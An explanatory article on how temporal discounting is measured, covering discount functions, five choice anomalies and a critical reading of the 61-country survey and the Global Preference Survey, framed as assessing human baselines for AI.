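# Temporal discounting across countries: what the human evidence shows and how far it can serve as a baseline for AI

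## How choices about delayed money are described

Temporal discounting is the tendency to value a reward less because it comes later. Someone who would rather have $500 today than $550 in a year discounts the later sum. Someone who would wait a year for $550 but not for $505 also discounts later money, but less steeply. Economists and psychologists study the tendency because many ordinary decisions involve weighing earlier rewards against later ones: saving or spending, taking a job now or staying in education, paying off a card or carrying a balance. They usually measure it by asking people to choose between an earlier and a later payment. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) collected 222 empirical papers on discounting and found that more than 60 per cent relied on such choices.

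### From one choice to a rate

In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) first asked people in the United States to choose between $500 now and $550 in 12 months. They used sums scaled to local incomes in 60 other countries. One answer only puts a bound on a person's rate, since someone who takes the $500 wants more than 10 per cent for a year's wait and someone who waits accepts 10 per cent or less. The questionnaire then varied the later sum. For people who took the money now, it rose to $600 and, if they still would not wait, to $750. For people who chose to wait, it fell to $510 and then $505.

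Such a series narrows down the indifference point, the delayed sum that a person finds exactly as good as a given sum now. A person who turns down a delayed $550 but accepts $600 has an indifference point between the two. Ruggeri and colleagues recorded $600 for that person, while other researchers use the midpoint, $575. Either figure is good enough to separate more patient people from less patient ones, though neither is precise.

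Suppose the indifference point is exactly $550. Then $550 in a year has a present value of $500, and the yearly discount rate is 10 per cent. Each dollar received in a year is worth 500/550 of a dollar now, or about 91 cents. Cohen and colleagues define the discount rate as the negative natural logarithm of that fraction, which is about 9.5 per cent. Published work uses both definitions, so the same answer can be reported as 10 or 9.5 per cent.

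A larger difficulty is that a discount rate in economic theory concerns well-being at different dates, while the questions concern payments, and people need not spend a payment on the day they receive it. They can save it or borrow against it. They may also doubt that the later payment will arrive, or expect prices to rise in the meantime. Cohen and colleagues point out that a choice about money shows the return a person requires for waiting, and that inferring a pure preference about time from it takes strong assumptions. The rates in the multi-country studies are best read as descriptions of how people choose between earlier and later payments.

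### Three discount functions

One indifference point gives a discount rate for only one delay. Extending this to other delays requires a discount function, the curve that gives the present value of a sum for each delay. This literature relies mainly on three such functions.

Exponential discounting applies one constant rate per unit of time:

V = A / (1 + r)^D

Here V is the present value, A the delayed sum, D the delay in years and r the yearly rate. Economists often write the same curve as V = A × δ^D, where δ (delta) is 1/(1 + r), the fraction of its value that the sum keeps with each added year of delay.

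Hyperbolic discounting has a rate that falls as the delay grows:

V = A / (1 + kD)

V, A and D mean what they did before, and k sets how steep the curve is. *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* recounts the formula's somewhat improvised history. The psychologist George Ainslie first conjectured that value was reward divided by delay. That makes a reward infinitely valuable as the delay approaches zero, and it doesn't allow one person to be more impatient than another. Adding the 1 fixed the first problem and adding k fixed the second, although, according to an interview with Ainslie that the paper quotes, "it never became fully clear how to interpret this 1".

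A person indifferent between $500 now and $550 in a year has r = 0.10 on the exponential curve and k = 0.10 per year on the hyperbolic one. To wait two years, that person would want 500 × 1.10 × 1.10, or $605, under exponential discounting and 500 × (1 + 0.10 × 2), or $600, under hyperbolic discounting. A respondent who thinks in round numbers could easily miss the five-dollar gap. At ten years the gap is much larger, with $1,297 under exponential discounting and $1,000 under hyperbolic, because the hyperbolic discounter wants 10 per cent more for the first year of waiting but only about 5 per cent more for the tenth.

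Quasi-hyperbolic discounting keeps the constant rate and adds a single penalty on everything that is not immediate:

V = A if the sum comes now; V = β × δ^D × A if it comes D periods later

The factor δ again shrinks the sum once per period. The extra factor β (beta), between 0 and 1, applies only once, however long the delay. When β is 1, the formula is the same as the exponential one.

If β = 0.8 and δ = 0.95 per year, $550 in a year is worth 0.8 × 0.95 × 550, or about $418 today, so the person prefers $500 now. If both payments are delayed by another year, the $500 is worth about $380 and the $550 about $397, so the person prefers to wait for the $550. The preference reverses only because neither payment is immediate any longer. If the person's preferences keep this form, they will reverse again a year later, when the $500 is available immediately, and the person will take it instead of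 waiting for the $550 as planned.

An exponential discounter never reverses a preference when both payments move back a year, because the delay multiplies both values by the same δ. Cohen and colleagues show that, among discount functions that depend only on how far off a reward is, the exponential is the only one with this consistency. The hyperbolic curve allows reversals, but they may appear only after longer delays. With k = 0.15 per year, a person takes $500 now over $550 in a year, and still takes the earlier sum when both payments move back by one year. By the time the $500 is four years away and the $550 five, the larger sum is worth slightly more to them, at $314.29 against $312.50. This person would appear consistent on a questionnaire that shifts the dates by only one year.

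In *Survey of time preference, delay discounting models*, Doyle (2013) reviews more than twenty curves and rearranges each to solve for its rate parameter. For the hyperbolic curve, this gives k = (A/V − 1)/D, which converts any indifference point into a k without statistics, even if the person does not discount hyperbolically. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) note in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* that human choices are still usually described with hyperbolic curves, but that nobody has settled whether the same form fits an AI language model.

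### Five anomalies

In this field, a choice anomaly is a pattern of choices that is inconsistent with discounting money at a constant rate. Calling a choice anomalous does not mean it is a mistake, and people who are shown their own anomalous choices often see nothing to correct. Loewenstein and Prelec (1992) listed such patterns in *Anomalies in Intertemporal Choice* and proposed a model to explain them. Ruggeri and colleagues tested four anomalies from that article, plus subadditivity, in 61 countries.

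The magnitude effect is the tendency to discount small sums more steeply than large ones. For example, someone might choose $500 today over $550 in a year, but choose $5,500 in a year over $5,000 today, even though waiting adds 10 per cent in both cases.

Gain-loss asymmetry means that people discount money they will receive more than money they must pay. Suppose someone who would rather receive $500 today than $550 in a year has a bill and can pay either $500 today or $550 in a year. If they discounted the bill as much as the gain, the later payment would seem smaller and they would put it off, but many people pay at once.

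People's choices about delayed money depend on whether the wording describes a delay or a speedup, an effect called delay-speedup asymmetry. For example, a person offered $500 now, or an extra $50 for waiting a year, takes the $500. The same person, told that $550 is due in a year and that getting the money today would mean giving up $50, chooses to wait, even though the sums and dates are the same. Scholten and Read give a similar example in *The Psychology of Intertemporal Tradeoffs*. People would want a good deal of compensation if a parcel due today came a week late, but would pay rather less to have a parcel due next week delivered today. They treat what they already expect as the starting point and see giving it up as a loss.

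Present bias means discounting an interval more when it starts now than when it starts later. In the example above, a person shows it by choosing $500 now over $550 in a year, but $550 in two years over $500 in one. Ruggeri and colleagues use the term for what others call the common difference effect, which is broader because the earlier interval need not start now. This difference helps distinguish hyperbolic from quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Scholten and Read describe a person who is indifferent between $100 in one month and $150 in four, but prefers $150 in twelve months to $100 in nine. Both intervals last three months, and neither starts now. A hyperbolic curve can produce this pattern, but a quasi-hyperbolic curve cannot, because its discount rate is constant after the present.

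*Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?* (Read, 2001) defines subadditivity as greater discounting over a delay when the delay is divided into parts than when it is left whole. Suppose a person needs 20 per cent more to wait from today until next year, and another 20 per cent to wait from next year until the year after. Together, those answers imply that the person would need $720 in two years to give up $500 today. Discounting is subadditive if the person accepts less than that, such as $650, when asked about the two years as a single delay.

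Hyperbolic discounting explains only one of the five effects, the common difference effect. In Scholten and Read's account of Loewenstein and Prelec's model, the falling discount rate produces that effect, while the magnitude effect and the two asymmetries come from how people value sums of money. Losses weigh more than gains, and people compare small sums differently from large ones. No function of delay alone can explain subadditivity, because such a function must give the same total discounting however the interval is divided. Subadditivity also complicates the case for hyperbolic discounting. Read found strong subadditivity and no sign of declining impatience in three experiments, which leaves open what makes choices look hyperbolic.

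### Three ways of asking

Indifference points come from questions, and the form of the question leaves its mark on them.

One way is to offer a short series of either-or choices, one at a time, like the series that rises from $550 to $600 to $750. Each question is easy, and the format works in other languages and currencies, but the results are coarse. A person who refuses even $750 has a discount rate above 50 per cent a year, but because the series ends there, it can't distinguish a rate of 60 per cent from a rate of 600 per cent.

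A price list puts many such choices on one page, and researchers look for the row where the person switches. The questionnaire for *How to measure time preferences* includes a list that compares $300 now with $250, $475, $900, $1,750 and further sums in ten years. Choosing $250 in ten years over $300 today would suggest inattention or a very unusual taste. A person who refuses $475 but accepts $900 has an indifference point between the two, which can be estimated as the midpoint, $687.50. This implies a k of about 0.13 per year on the hyperbolic curve, or a constant rate of about 8.6 per cent on the exponential. One delay is not enough to tell which curve fits better. In a staircase, a computer chooses each new sum based on the last answer, approaching the indifference point from above and below. A staircase needs fewer questions than a full list and can mix several delays, which makes it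 harder for people to repeat an earlier answer to look consistent.

Researchers can also ask for the indifference point directly. In a matching question, the person fills in the amount in ten years that would be as attractive as $300 now. One answer gives an exact figure, without the researcher suggesting possible answers. But people find it hard to come up with a number, so they fall back on round multiples or on rules such as adding $100 for each year of waiting. The discount curve fitted to their answers then describes the rule rather than their preferences.

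Matching has tended to produce lower discount rates than choosing, possibly because people who see a list of increasingly large later sums infer that they should want compensation for waiting. The first question also affects later answers. People who are first offered $100 now or $103 in a year are more willing to accept $120 later than people who are first offered $100 now or $140 in a year. Measured rates may therefore differ between two countries only because their participants answered different questionnaires.

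### What "discounting generalises" can mean

Most of what psychologists know about choice comes from studying a narrow part of humanity. *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010) called this group WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and argued that researchers had been using studies of it to make claims about human beings in general. The review found substantial variation between populations in results from across the behavioural sciences. Discounting research was similarly skewed, and about two-thirds of the papers that Cohen and colleagues collected studied people in the United States or Europe. Discounting research also had its own reason for concern, because waiting a year for money is a different choice where prices are stable and banks pay out than where prices are unstable and banks may not pay.

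When researchers studied discounting in other countries, "discounting generalises" came to cover at least four claims, and evidence for one often does not support another.

The weakest claim is that people everywhere discount. It requires only that a good number of people in each country turn down a larger sum because it comes later, so it would hold even if the typical discount rate were 5 per cent in one country and 200 per cent in another. It also does not require every individual to discount, a reservation Ruggeri and colleagues make when they call temporal discounting "globalizable (though not universal)".

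The claim that the same anomalies appear everywhere can be tested without fitting a discount curve, using pairs of questions such as a choice between $500 sooner and $550 later, followed by one between $5,000 sooner and $5,500 later. This claim does not follow from people everywhere discounting, because a country of exponential discounters could discount heavily and never show present bias. An anomaly could also appear in every country without being equally common in each.

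To show that one form of curve fits everywhere, a researcher needs indifference points from the same people at several delays, spread widely enough to distinguish the possible curves. A single delay cannot distinguish them, and delays of one and two years are not much better, as the comparison of $605 and $600 showed. A shared curve would still leave most of the anomalies unexplained, because they do not come from the curve.

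The strongest claim is that the parameter values are the same across countries, and a numerical human baseline would need this to be true. The claim assumes that people share a common discount curve, because k, the discount rate in the hyperbolic model, changes with the delay in the question if people do not discount hyperbolically. It also assumes that the questions use the same format and comparable sums, since people tend to discount larger sums less steeply (the magnitude effect). The values must also be in the same unit, as a k of 0.01 per day is a k of 3.65 per year.

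## The 61-country survey of delayed-money choices

Earlier multi-country studies had mostly measured the switching point, the sum at which a person stops taking money now and agrees to wait. Ruggeri and colleagues thought this too narrow, since two populations can have different switching points and still make the same kinds of inconsistent choices, or anomalies. In 2021 they and more than a hundred collaborators gave a short questionnaire to people in 61 countries, covering five anomalies as well as the switching point. They concluded that discounting and the anomalies occur all over the world, and that people within a country differ more from one another than countries do. A reviewer in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* (2022), the published record of the article's review, called the data set "among the largest and arguably most important" on choices of this kind. However,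 several of the questions could not measure what the researchers intended.

### The questions

The smaller sum in each country was about a tenth of average monthly household income, rounded to a convenient figure, and the ratios between sums were the same everywhere. The first set of questions began, in the American version, with a choice between $500 now and $550 in 12 months. The set ended when a person switched, so nobody answered more than three of its questions, and it produced a score from 0 to 5.

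| Points | Answers on small gains | Return the person wants for waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Waits even for $505 | 1% or less |
| 1 | Waits for $510 but not $505 | 1% to 2% |
| 2 | Waits for $550 but not $510 | 2% to 10% |
| 3 | Waits for $600 but not $550 | 10% to 20% |
| 4 | Waits for $750 but not $600 | 20% to 50% |
| 5 | Refuses even $750 | More than 50% |

The second set used the same amounts, but as payments. People first chose between paying $500 now and paying $550 in a year. The later payment then increased for those who postponed and decreased for those who paid now. People scored 0 points if they always paid now and 5 if they always postponed, because someone who discounts future money should mind a future payment less. The third set again offered people money, this time in amounts based on a full month's income, starting with a choice between $5,000 now and $5,500 in 12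 months.

Four single questions followed, with amounts that depended on the person's answers to the first set. For example, the present-bias question offered someone who had refused $550 but accepted $600 a choice between $500 in 12 months and $600 in 24. The subadditivity question offered the same person $500 now or $700 in 24 months. Ruggeri and colleagues got the $700 by doubling the $100 difference. The last two questions again offered $500 now or $600 in a year, but one described the $100 as a bonus for waiting and the other described it as a deduction for early payment. The researchers found these two questions redundant and used only the deduction question to measure delay-speedup asymmetry.

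Each sooner choice on the four single questions added one point, which brought the maximum to 19. All the choices were hypothetical. The later questions depended on an answer from the first set, so everyone saw the questions in the same order, except for the two delay-speedup questions.

### Who answered

The researchers invited early-career researchers around the world to collaborate and encouraged them to include places that behavioural research usually neglects, so the countries were not selected systematically. The survey covered 29 countries in Europe, 11 in Asia, 8 in the Americas, 6 in the Middle East and North Africa, 5 in sub-Saharan Africa and 2 in Oceania. Respondents could take it in any of 40 languages. Collaborators found respondents by posting links under news articles, in forums and in discussion groups for sports supporters, and by asking charities and other local organisations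 to pass the survey on. Only respondents in Japan were paid, and their payment did not depend on their choices.

Of the 25,877 people who started the questionnaire, 13,629 remained in the data. The researchers dropped 9,434 for not finishing, 6,141 for failing an attention check and 5,870 for answering too fast, and many people were dropped for more than one reason. The attention check asked whether people would rather receive a tenth of a month's income now or pay the same amount in a year. Someone who clicks without reading has an even chance of passing it. The researchers acknowledged this in their reply to the reviewers and said they had relied on the exclusion of fast answers to catch such people.

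That limit removed anyone who took less than two minutes or was far faster than the median. Matúš Adamkovič, one of the reviewers, suggested that two minutes might be too lenient. The researchers responded with an analysis that tightened only the limits on implausible incomes and assets, so the effect of a stricter time limit remains unknown.

The 61 countries hold about 76 per cent of the world's population, but the samples are not representative of that population. Respondents were mostly educated people with internet access who were willing to answer questions about money without pay. Ruggeri and colleagues report a mean age of 34, and 72 per cent of respondents had at least a bachelor's degree. In Pakistan 89 per cent did, although only about 12 per cent of the country's adults aged 25 to 64 have any education beyond secondary school. Sample sizes ranged from 55 in Moldova to 665 in Canada,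 with a median of 209.

### Scores within and between countries

The mean score was 10.3 out of 19, and country means ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. A score near the middle of this scale is weak evidence about discounting, because a person who answered every question by tossing a coin would average 2.5 points on each of the three sets and half a point on each of the four single questions, for a total of 9.5.

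Respondents averaged 3.6 on small gains, well above chance, and 1.5 on payments, well below it. They tended to want money soon and also to pay soon. Adding the two scores together largely cancels out these tendencies, so the separate scores are more informative.

The results for small gains are enough to support the weakest claim about generalising, that people everywhere discount. The lowest country average was 2.6, in Denmark, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland. Since the maximum score was 5, at least half the respondents even there must have refused at least one larger later sum. Random answers would produce a similar average, but the same four countries averaged between 0.6 and 1.2 on payments, which careless answering would not explain. Wealthier respondents generally scored lower, so samples this educated may understate how common discounting is.

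The strongest claim, that people discount at the same rate everywhere, fits the answers to the same questions poorly. Lebanon averaged 4.8 on small gains, which is possible only if at least three-quarters of respondents there refused a 50 per cent return for waiting a year. In Denmark, many people must have accepted 10 per cent or less. The choice of questions also affects which country looks most impatient. Argentina looked most impatient on the total score because its respondents were more willing to postpone payments, scoring 3.6 points on those questions against Lebanon's 1.6, but Lebanon scored higher on both sets of gains.

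Ruggeri and colleagues described the differences between national means as modest. Adamkovič objected that Japan and Argentina were about two standard deviations apart, a very large gap by the usual standards of psychology. If scores in Japan followed a normal curve, about 96 per cent of Japanese respondents would fall below the Argentine average.

The researchers replied, in the file from Nature Human Behaviour, that individual scores spanned at least 12 points within every country, while the highest and lowest national means were only 7 points apart. That comparison favours their conclusion because averages always vary less than the individuals behind them. Their better argument was that country accounted for at most 20 per cent of the variance in individuals' total scores, and about 10 per cent once the statistical model included national characteristics such as income and inequality.

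The 20 per cent figure means that most of the variation lies within countries. It also means that the standard deviation of national averages is nearly half that of individuals, since the square root of 0.20 is about 0.45. The large variation within countries suggests that the answers of Argentines and Japanese people overlap, but the differences between national averages are a problem for anyone who wants one average to represent both. The 10 per cent figure doesn't solve this problem, because it excludes differences that national income and inequality account for, and those differences are still present in the answers.

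The published scores also need checking. Adamkovič could not get the analysis code to run. While looking into this, the researchers found that the code had added one point to every score, which is why a 2021 discussion paper by Ruggeri and colleagues gave a mean of 11.3. They corrected that error before publication, but another remains in the supplement, which gives the United States the same mean as Argentina, 14.1. The American figure is impossible because respondents there averaged 6.8 points on the three sets combined, and the four single questions could add no more than 4. The figures for the United Kingdom, Uruguay and Vietnam, in neighbouring rows, also seem to belong to other rows. A researcher who needs a national baseline from this study should calculate it from the raw data.

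### Income, inequality, assets and debt

People in richer countries tended to score lower, although the relationship was weak. A country one standard deviation above average in GDP per head (on a logarithmic scale) had scores 0.07 standard deviations lower, or about a quarter of a point out of 19. The relationship came from the questions about gains, and GDP had no clear connection with answers to the questions about payments.

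The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and rises towards 1 as income becomes more concentrated. The article reports an effect of 0.09 standard deviations with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.06, which cannot be right because it excludes the estimate. The main results table in the supplement by Ruggeri and colleagues gives 0.02 to 0.16. This is surely the right interval, as a second analysis with different statistical methods gave 0.02 to 0.17. The misprint was already in the 2021 discussion paper and also appears elsewhere in the supplement.

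The result is less secure than it looks in the article, because the corrected interval implies a p-value of about 0.01 rather than the reported 0.002. The researchers had set 0.01 as their threshold for significance. In their second analysis, slightly more than half of the plausible values were within 0.10 of zero, and they wrote that the effect could be considered weak. The effect is about a third of a point on the 19-point scale.

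Respondents' income relative to their national median did not predict their scores. On this basis, the researchers argue against treating poor people as unusually impatient by nature. When a reviewer asked for more evidence, they divided respondents by income and countries by inequality. People with low to average incomes had higher scores only in the more unequal countries, and high earners in very unequal countries scored higher than poor people in very equal ones. The researchers called the effect minor.

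Assets mattered more than income. Scores fell as people's assets grew, except among the very wealthiest. People with more debt also had lower scores, especially at low and medium levels of debt, though one would expect higher scores if debt were mainly a sign of impatience. Banks may lend to people who are better off in ways the model did not capture, but the survey data are not enough to tell.

All these measures together, along with age, education, employment and inflation, accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation between individuals. They explained national averages better, and inflation had the strongest relationship with those averages. These relationships don't establish causation. In 2021 Ruggeri and colleagues wrote that inequality and financial circumstances "impact population choice patterns", but they changed this to a claim about correlation after the reviewers objected.

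### How many anomalies chance would produce

Not counting subadditivity, the researchers found that 54 per cent of respondents showed at least one anomaly, 33 per cent showed more than one and only 2 per cent showed four. The researchers present these figures as evidence that the anomalies are robust around the world, but do not compare them with what random answers would produce.

The article's definitions are enough to calculate how often random answers would produce these anomalies. Each of the four anomalies combines taking $500 now over $550 in a year with one other answer. For the magnitude effect, the other answer is waiting for $5,500, and for gain-loss asymmetry it is paying $500 at once. A person who answered by tossing a coin would show any given anomaly a quarter of the time. Half of all coin-tossers would wait for the $550 and so could not show any of the four. Of the other half,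 one in 16 would avoid all four, so 47 per cent of all coin-tossers would show at least one.

| | Coin-tossing | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Gain-loss asymmetry | 25% | 40.1% |
| Delay-speedup asymmetry | 25% | 29% |
| Magnitude effect | 25% | 13.8% or 20% |
| Present bias | 25% | 15% |
| Subadditivity | 12.5% | 10.7% |
| At least one of the first four | 47% | 54% |
| Two or more of the first four | 34% | 33% |
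| All of the first four | 3% | 2% |

The figure for subadditivity assumes that showing it requires three particular answers, one for each interval. The magnitude effect has two survey figures because the article and the supplement disagree. The article presents its figure, 13.8 per cent, as the lowest of the four main rates, but the lowest in the supplement is present bias, at 15 per cent, so the article may have attached the number to the wrong anomaly. The subadditivity rates don't quite match either. New Zealand has the highest rate in the article, at 20.7 per cent, but only 16 per cent in the supplement.

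Respondents' answers about gains and payments show that they were not choosing at random. But a rate of 15 or 20 per cent does not establish an anomaly unless it exceeds the rate of the opposite inconsistency. For the magnitude effect, more people would have to take $500 now but wait for $5,500 than wait for $550 but take $5,000 now. If the two groups were the same size, the inconsistencies would look like noise. Ruggeri and colleagues did calculate how many people made other kinds of inconsistent choices, but their 54 per cent figure counts only the named anomalies.

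Average scores offer a partial substitute. In all 61 countries, respondents' average scores were lower both for payments and for large gains than for small gains. Noise would not produce differences in the same direction in all 61 countries. Gain-loss asymmetry and the magnitude effect therefore appear to be widespread, at least among people like these respondents, and the evidence for them is stronger than the article's own percentages suggest.

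Even gain-loss asymmetry may have another explanation. A person who always chooses "now" takes the money now and pays the bill now, and so counts as showing the asymmetry. That person shows none of the other three main anomalies, which all require choosing "later" at least once. In Lebanon, 67 per cent showed gain-loss asymmetry, and 51 per cent showed exactly one anomaly. This pattern could reflect a real difference between gains and losses or a wish to settle everything immediately, and the questionnaire could not distinguish the two.

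The small share of variation between countries does not show that the other anomalies are real. Differences between countries accounted for between 2 per cent of the variation (for the magnitude effect) and 8 per cent (for present bias), which Ruggeri and colleagues took as a sign of consistency around the world. But random answering would also produce the same rate in every country, and so a share close to zero. A low share is therefore good evidence of a common pattern only when separate evidence shows that the pattern is real.

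The article also states that people at all income levels and in all regions are more likely than not to show an anomaly. According to the supplement, however, more than half of respondents in 13 countries showed none of the four anomalies. The share ranged from 51 per cent in Switzerland to 66 per cent in Uruguay.

### Questions built on a sum already accepted

A more basic problem with the present-bias question is that the survey re-offered a sum the person had already accepted. To detect present bias, a researcher has to find a later sum that the person refuses when the interval starts now, then offer the same sum with both dates moved back.

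Two people who discount differently can give identical answers in the survey. For example, one might discount exponentially and need 15 per cent more for each year of waiting, while the other is a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with β = 0.9 and δ = 0.95 per year. Both would take $500 now over $550 in a year, but would wait a year for $600. Both would also choose $600 in 24 months over $500 in 12, and they would give the same answer to the subadditivity question.

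Yet only the second person is present-biased. That person would choose $550 in 24 months over $500 in 12, because 0.95 × 550 is about $522. This would reverse the earlier refusal of $550, but nobody asked the person to make this second choice. Someone who accepted $600 the first time but chooses $500 the second time is less patient when both payments are in the future, which is the opposite of present bias.

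Only people who refused every sum in the first set could show a genuine reversal. They had no accepted sum to carry over, so they presumably saw the highest one, $750, again. Those who refused it when the choice was immediate but accepted it when the choice was set a year later showed present bias.

Ruggeri and colleagues say they scored this anomaly, which they put at 15 per cent, as they had planned before collecting the data. The example in their article compares the later choice with the person's first answer, about $550. If they compared the answer to the matched question with that first answer, someone who refused $550, accepted $600 and then accepted $600 again would count as present-biased despite making no inconsistent choice.

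The national figures fit this explanation better than the view that the present-bias rate counts only genuine reversals. Germany had a present-bias rate of 26 per cent but averaged only 2.7 points on small gains. For all of those reversals to be genuine, at least 26 per cent of German respondents would have had to refuse a 50 per cent return, then accept it when both dates were a year later. The rest would have to average less than 2 points, which means accepting quite small returns. This is barely possible arithmetically, and hard to believe.

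The measure of delay-speedup asymmetry has the same weakness. Someone who accepts $600 in a year over $500 now, and later declines to give up $100 for early payment, has made the same choice twice. Choosing to wait shows an effect of wording only if the person would have taken the money now under the other wording. The rates of 15 per cent for present bias and 29 per cent for delay-speedup asymmetry are therefore poor evidence that either anomaly occurs everywhere, and poor targets for reproducing human behaviour. Their associations with national wealth are hard to interpret for the same reason. The article also describes GDP as having a positive effect on delay-speedup asymmetry, but the odds ratio is 0.95, which means the asymmetry was slightly less common in richer countries.

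### The subadditivity question

The survey doubles the difference between the two payments when it doubles the delay, which makes it hard to see whether people discount two separate years more than the same two years taken together. Suppose a person discounts exponentially and needs 19 per cent more for each year of waiting. To give up $500 now, that person needs $595 in 12 months, and so refuses $550 and accepts $600. To wait 24 months, the same person needs 500 × 1.19 × 1.19, or about $708, and so refuses the $700 on offer.

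This person accepts the sum offered for each year separately but refuses the sum offered for the two years together. These choices are consistent, because 20 per cent a year compounds to 44 per cent over two years, and the researchers offered only 40 per cent by adding 20 and 20. But the choices look as if dividing the delay had made the person more patient, which is the reverse of subadditivity.

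The mismatch affects exponential discounters who need a return of between 18.3 and 20 per cent a year to wait. It is larger among people who accepted $750, for whom doubling the difference gives an offer of $1,000 after 24 months. An exponential discounter accepts that offer only if they need 41.4 per cent a year or less, so those who need between 41.4 and 50 per cent refuse it.

Accepting the $700 does not show subadditivity either, because an exponential discounter who needs 15 per cent a year would require only $661 after two years. Ruggeri and colleagues note that nobody could count as both present-biased and subadditive, which suggests that respondents counted as subadditive only if they refused $600 in the second year and then accepted $700 over the two years together.

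Even this combination of choices can come from someone who is not subadditive. A person might want 12 per cent to wait the first year and 22 per cent to wait the second. They would accept $600 in 12 months, but would refuse $600 in 24 months over $500 in 12. They would need $683 to wait the full two years, so they would accept $700. Their discounting gets steeper over time, but their discount over two years is exactly the two one-year discounts combined. The article describes its criteria for subadditivity as stricter than for the other anomalies, and the rate of 10.7 per cent may miss some people who are subadditive, but it can also include people who are not. The published figures don't show which error is larger.

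### Why the survey cannot identify a discount curve

Two reviewers wanted something closer to discount rates. One suggested, but did not require, estimating k, the steepness parameter, with modern statistical methods. Another asked for a table of annual rates for each country and type of question, so that readers could compare the survey with other studies. The researchers preferred a score that did not depend on any theory of discounting. In the exchange published by Nature Human Behaviour, they said that modelling discount rates was beyond the scope of the article, and they answered the request for a table with a list of the sums used in each country.

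This was probably wise, given how coarse the answers were. The first set of questions only places each person's required return within a band, and at least three-quarters of the Lebanese sample fell into the top band, which had no upper limit. Only one question covers a delay of two years from today, and participants could only answer yes or no to a single sum.

That one answer does very little to distinguish the curves. A hyperbolic discounter needs exactly twice as much extra money for two years as for one, so anyone who discounts hyperbolically and accepts $600 after one year also accepts $700 after two. With k = 0.19 per year, the person needs $690. An exponential discounter who needs 19 per cent a year refuses the $700, as calculated above, but one who needs 10 to 18 per cent accepts it. Among people who switched at $600, the two curves therefore lead to different answers only for those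 in the top two percentage points of the band, and a careless click could produce the same refusal.

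## Representative national surveys of patience

Most respondents in the 61-country survey had a degree, and all had volunteered. The Global Preference Survey put similar questions to people a polling company had selected at random. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports the answers of about 80,000 people in 76 countries, which hold about 90 per cent of the world's population. The survey also covered risk, trust, altruism and reciprocity, all in seven or eight minutes, so it measured time preference with only a short sequence of choices about money and a self-rating. The researchers combined the two into a patience score, which measures how willing a person is to wait compared with the other respondents.

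Gallup asked the questions as part of its 2012 World Poll. For face-to-face interviews, it drew clusters of households, chose households within them along a random route, and picked one person aged 15 or over in each, for example whoever had the most recent birthday. The median sample was 1,000 people, with about 500 in Haiti and Suriname and more than 2,500 in China, India and Iran. Gallup also supplied weights to match each sample to the national population by sex, age and, where good figures existed, education or social status.

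Some samples still have large gaps. The United Arab Emirates sample excludes non-Arabs, who make up more than half of the adult population, and the Jordan sample excludes six governorates with about 14 per cent of the country's people.

### Five choices and a self-rating

The money questions form a staircase. In the German version, a person chooses between €100 today and €154 in 12 months. The €100 stays the same throughout, while the later sum rises after each choice of money today and falls after each choice to wait. One respondent might answer like this:

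| Question | Offer in 12 months | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €154 | €100 today |
| 2 | €185 | Wait |
| 3 | €169 | Wait |
| 4 | €161 | €100 today |
| 5 | €165 | Wait |

This person's indifference point lies between €161 and €165, so they want a return of 61 to 65 per cent for waiting a year. Falk and colleagues number the staircase's 32 possible endings from 1 (least patient) to 32 (most patient), and this person scores 14. A person who scores 32 accepts €103, and a person who scores 1 refuses even €215.

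Five questions therefore narrow the delayed payment most people require to a range of a few euros. The staircase is especially useful for impatient respondents, because 17 of its 32 endings cover required returns above 50 per cent, which the 61-country survey grouped into a single band. It is less precise for very patient people, since it cannot distinguish someone who requires a 1 per cent return from someone who requires 2 per cent.

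Before the main survey, Gallup tested the questions on more than 220 people in 22 countries. Some of them, especially in countries with high or volatile inflation, said their answer would depend on prices, or that they would always take the money today because they could not predict prices. The researchers therefore added "Please assume there is no inflation" to the question. It is unclear whether people can set aside their experience of rising prices because an interviewer asks them to.

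Falk and colleagues set the sums in each country at the same share of median income as the German amounts, then rounded them so that people could compare them easily. In Vietnam, for example, 323,000 dong was meant to correspond to €202.

The Vietnamese questionnaire mistakenly printed 246,000 dong there, equivalent to the €154 that people had already refused in the first question. The mistake affected 676 of the 1,000 respondents, and the researchers gave them all a score of 4.5. To reach that question, a person had to turn down the equivalents of both €154 and €185, so about two-thirds of the Vietnamese sample refused an 85 per cent return for waiting a year, even though they were told to assume stable prices. In Iran, every sum was ten times too large, and Falk and colleagues could not correct for this. If Iranians discount large sums less steeply than small ones, as people elsewhere tend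 to, the error would make them look more patient than they are.

The self-rating asks people how willing they are, from 0 to 10, to give up something that benefits them today to benefit more in the future. Falk and colleagues express both answers in standard deviations from the world average, then weight the staircase at 0.712 and the self-rating at 0.288. They chose the items and weights that best predicted the paid choices of 409 German students. *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe* (Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) repeated this comparison of survey answers with paid choices among almost 2,000 people in five countries.

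Someone who scores 0.5 standard deviations above average on the staircase and 0.2 below average on the self-rating has a weighted sum of 0.712 × 0.5 − 0.288 × 0.2, or about 0.30. A final rescaling gives the whole world sample a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

### Which countries score as patient

The regional averages in Falk and colleagues separate the rich West from everywhere else:

| Region | Countries | Average patience |
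|---|---|---|
| United States, Canada and Australia | 3 | 0.73 |
| Western Europe | 11 | 0.49 |
| South and East Asia | 13 | 0.00 |
| Eastern Europe | 16 | −0.12 |
| North Africa and the Middle East | 9 | −0.14 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 11 | −0.16 |
| South America | 13 | −0.21 |

The ten most patient countries all belong to the top two groups, and the Scandinavian countries score particularly high. The other five regions lie within about a fifth of a standard deviation of one another. In Asia, China, Japan and South Korea are notably more patient than their neighbours.

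Of the 2,850 pairs of countries, 83 per cent differ in patience at the 1 per cent significance level. These differences can be small, because with 1,000 people from each country a gap of about 0.12 standard deviations is enough to be significant.

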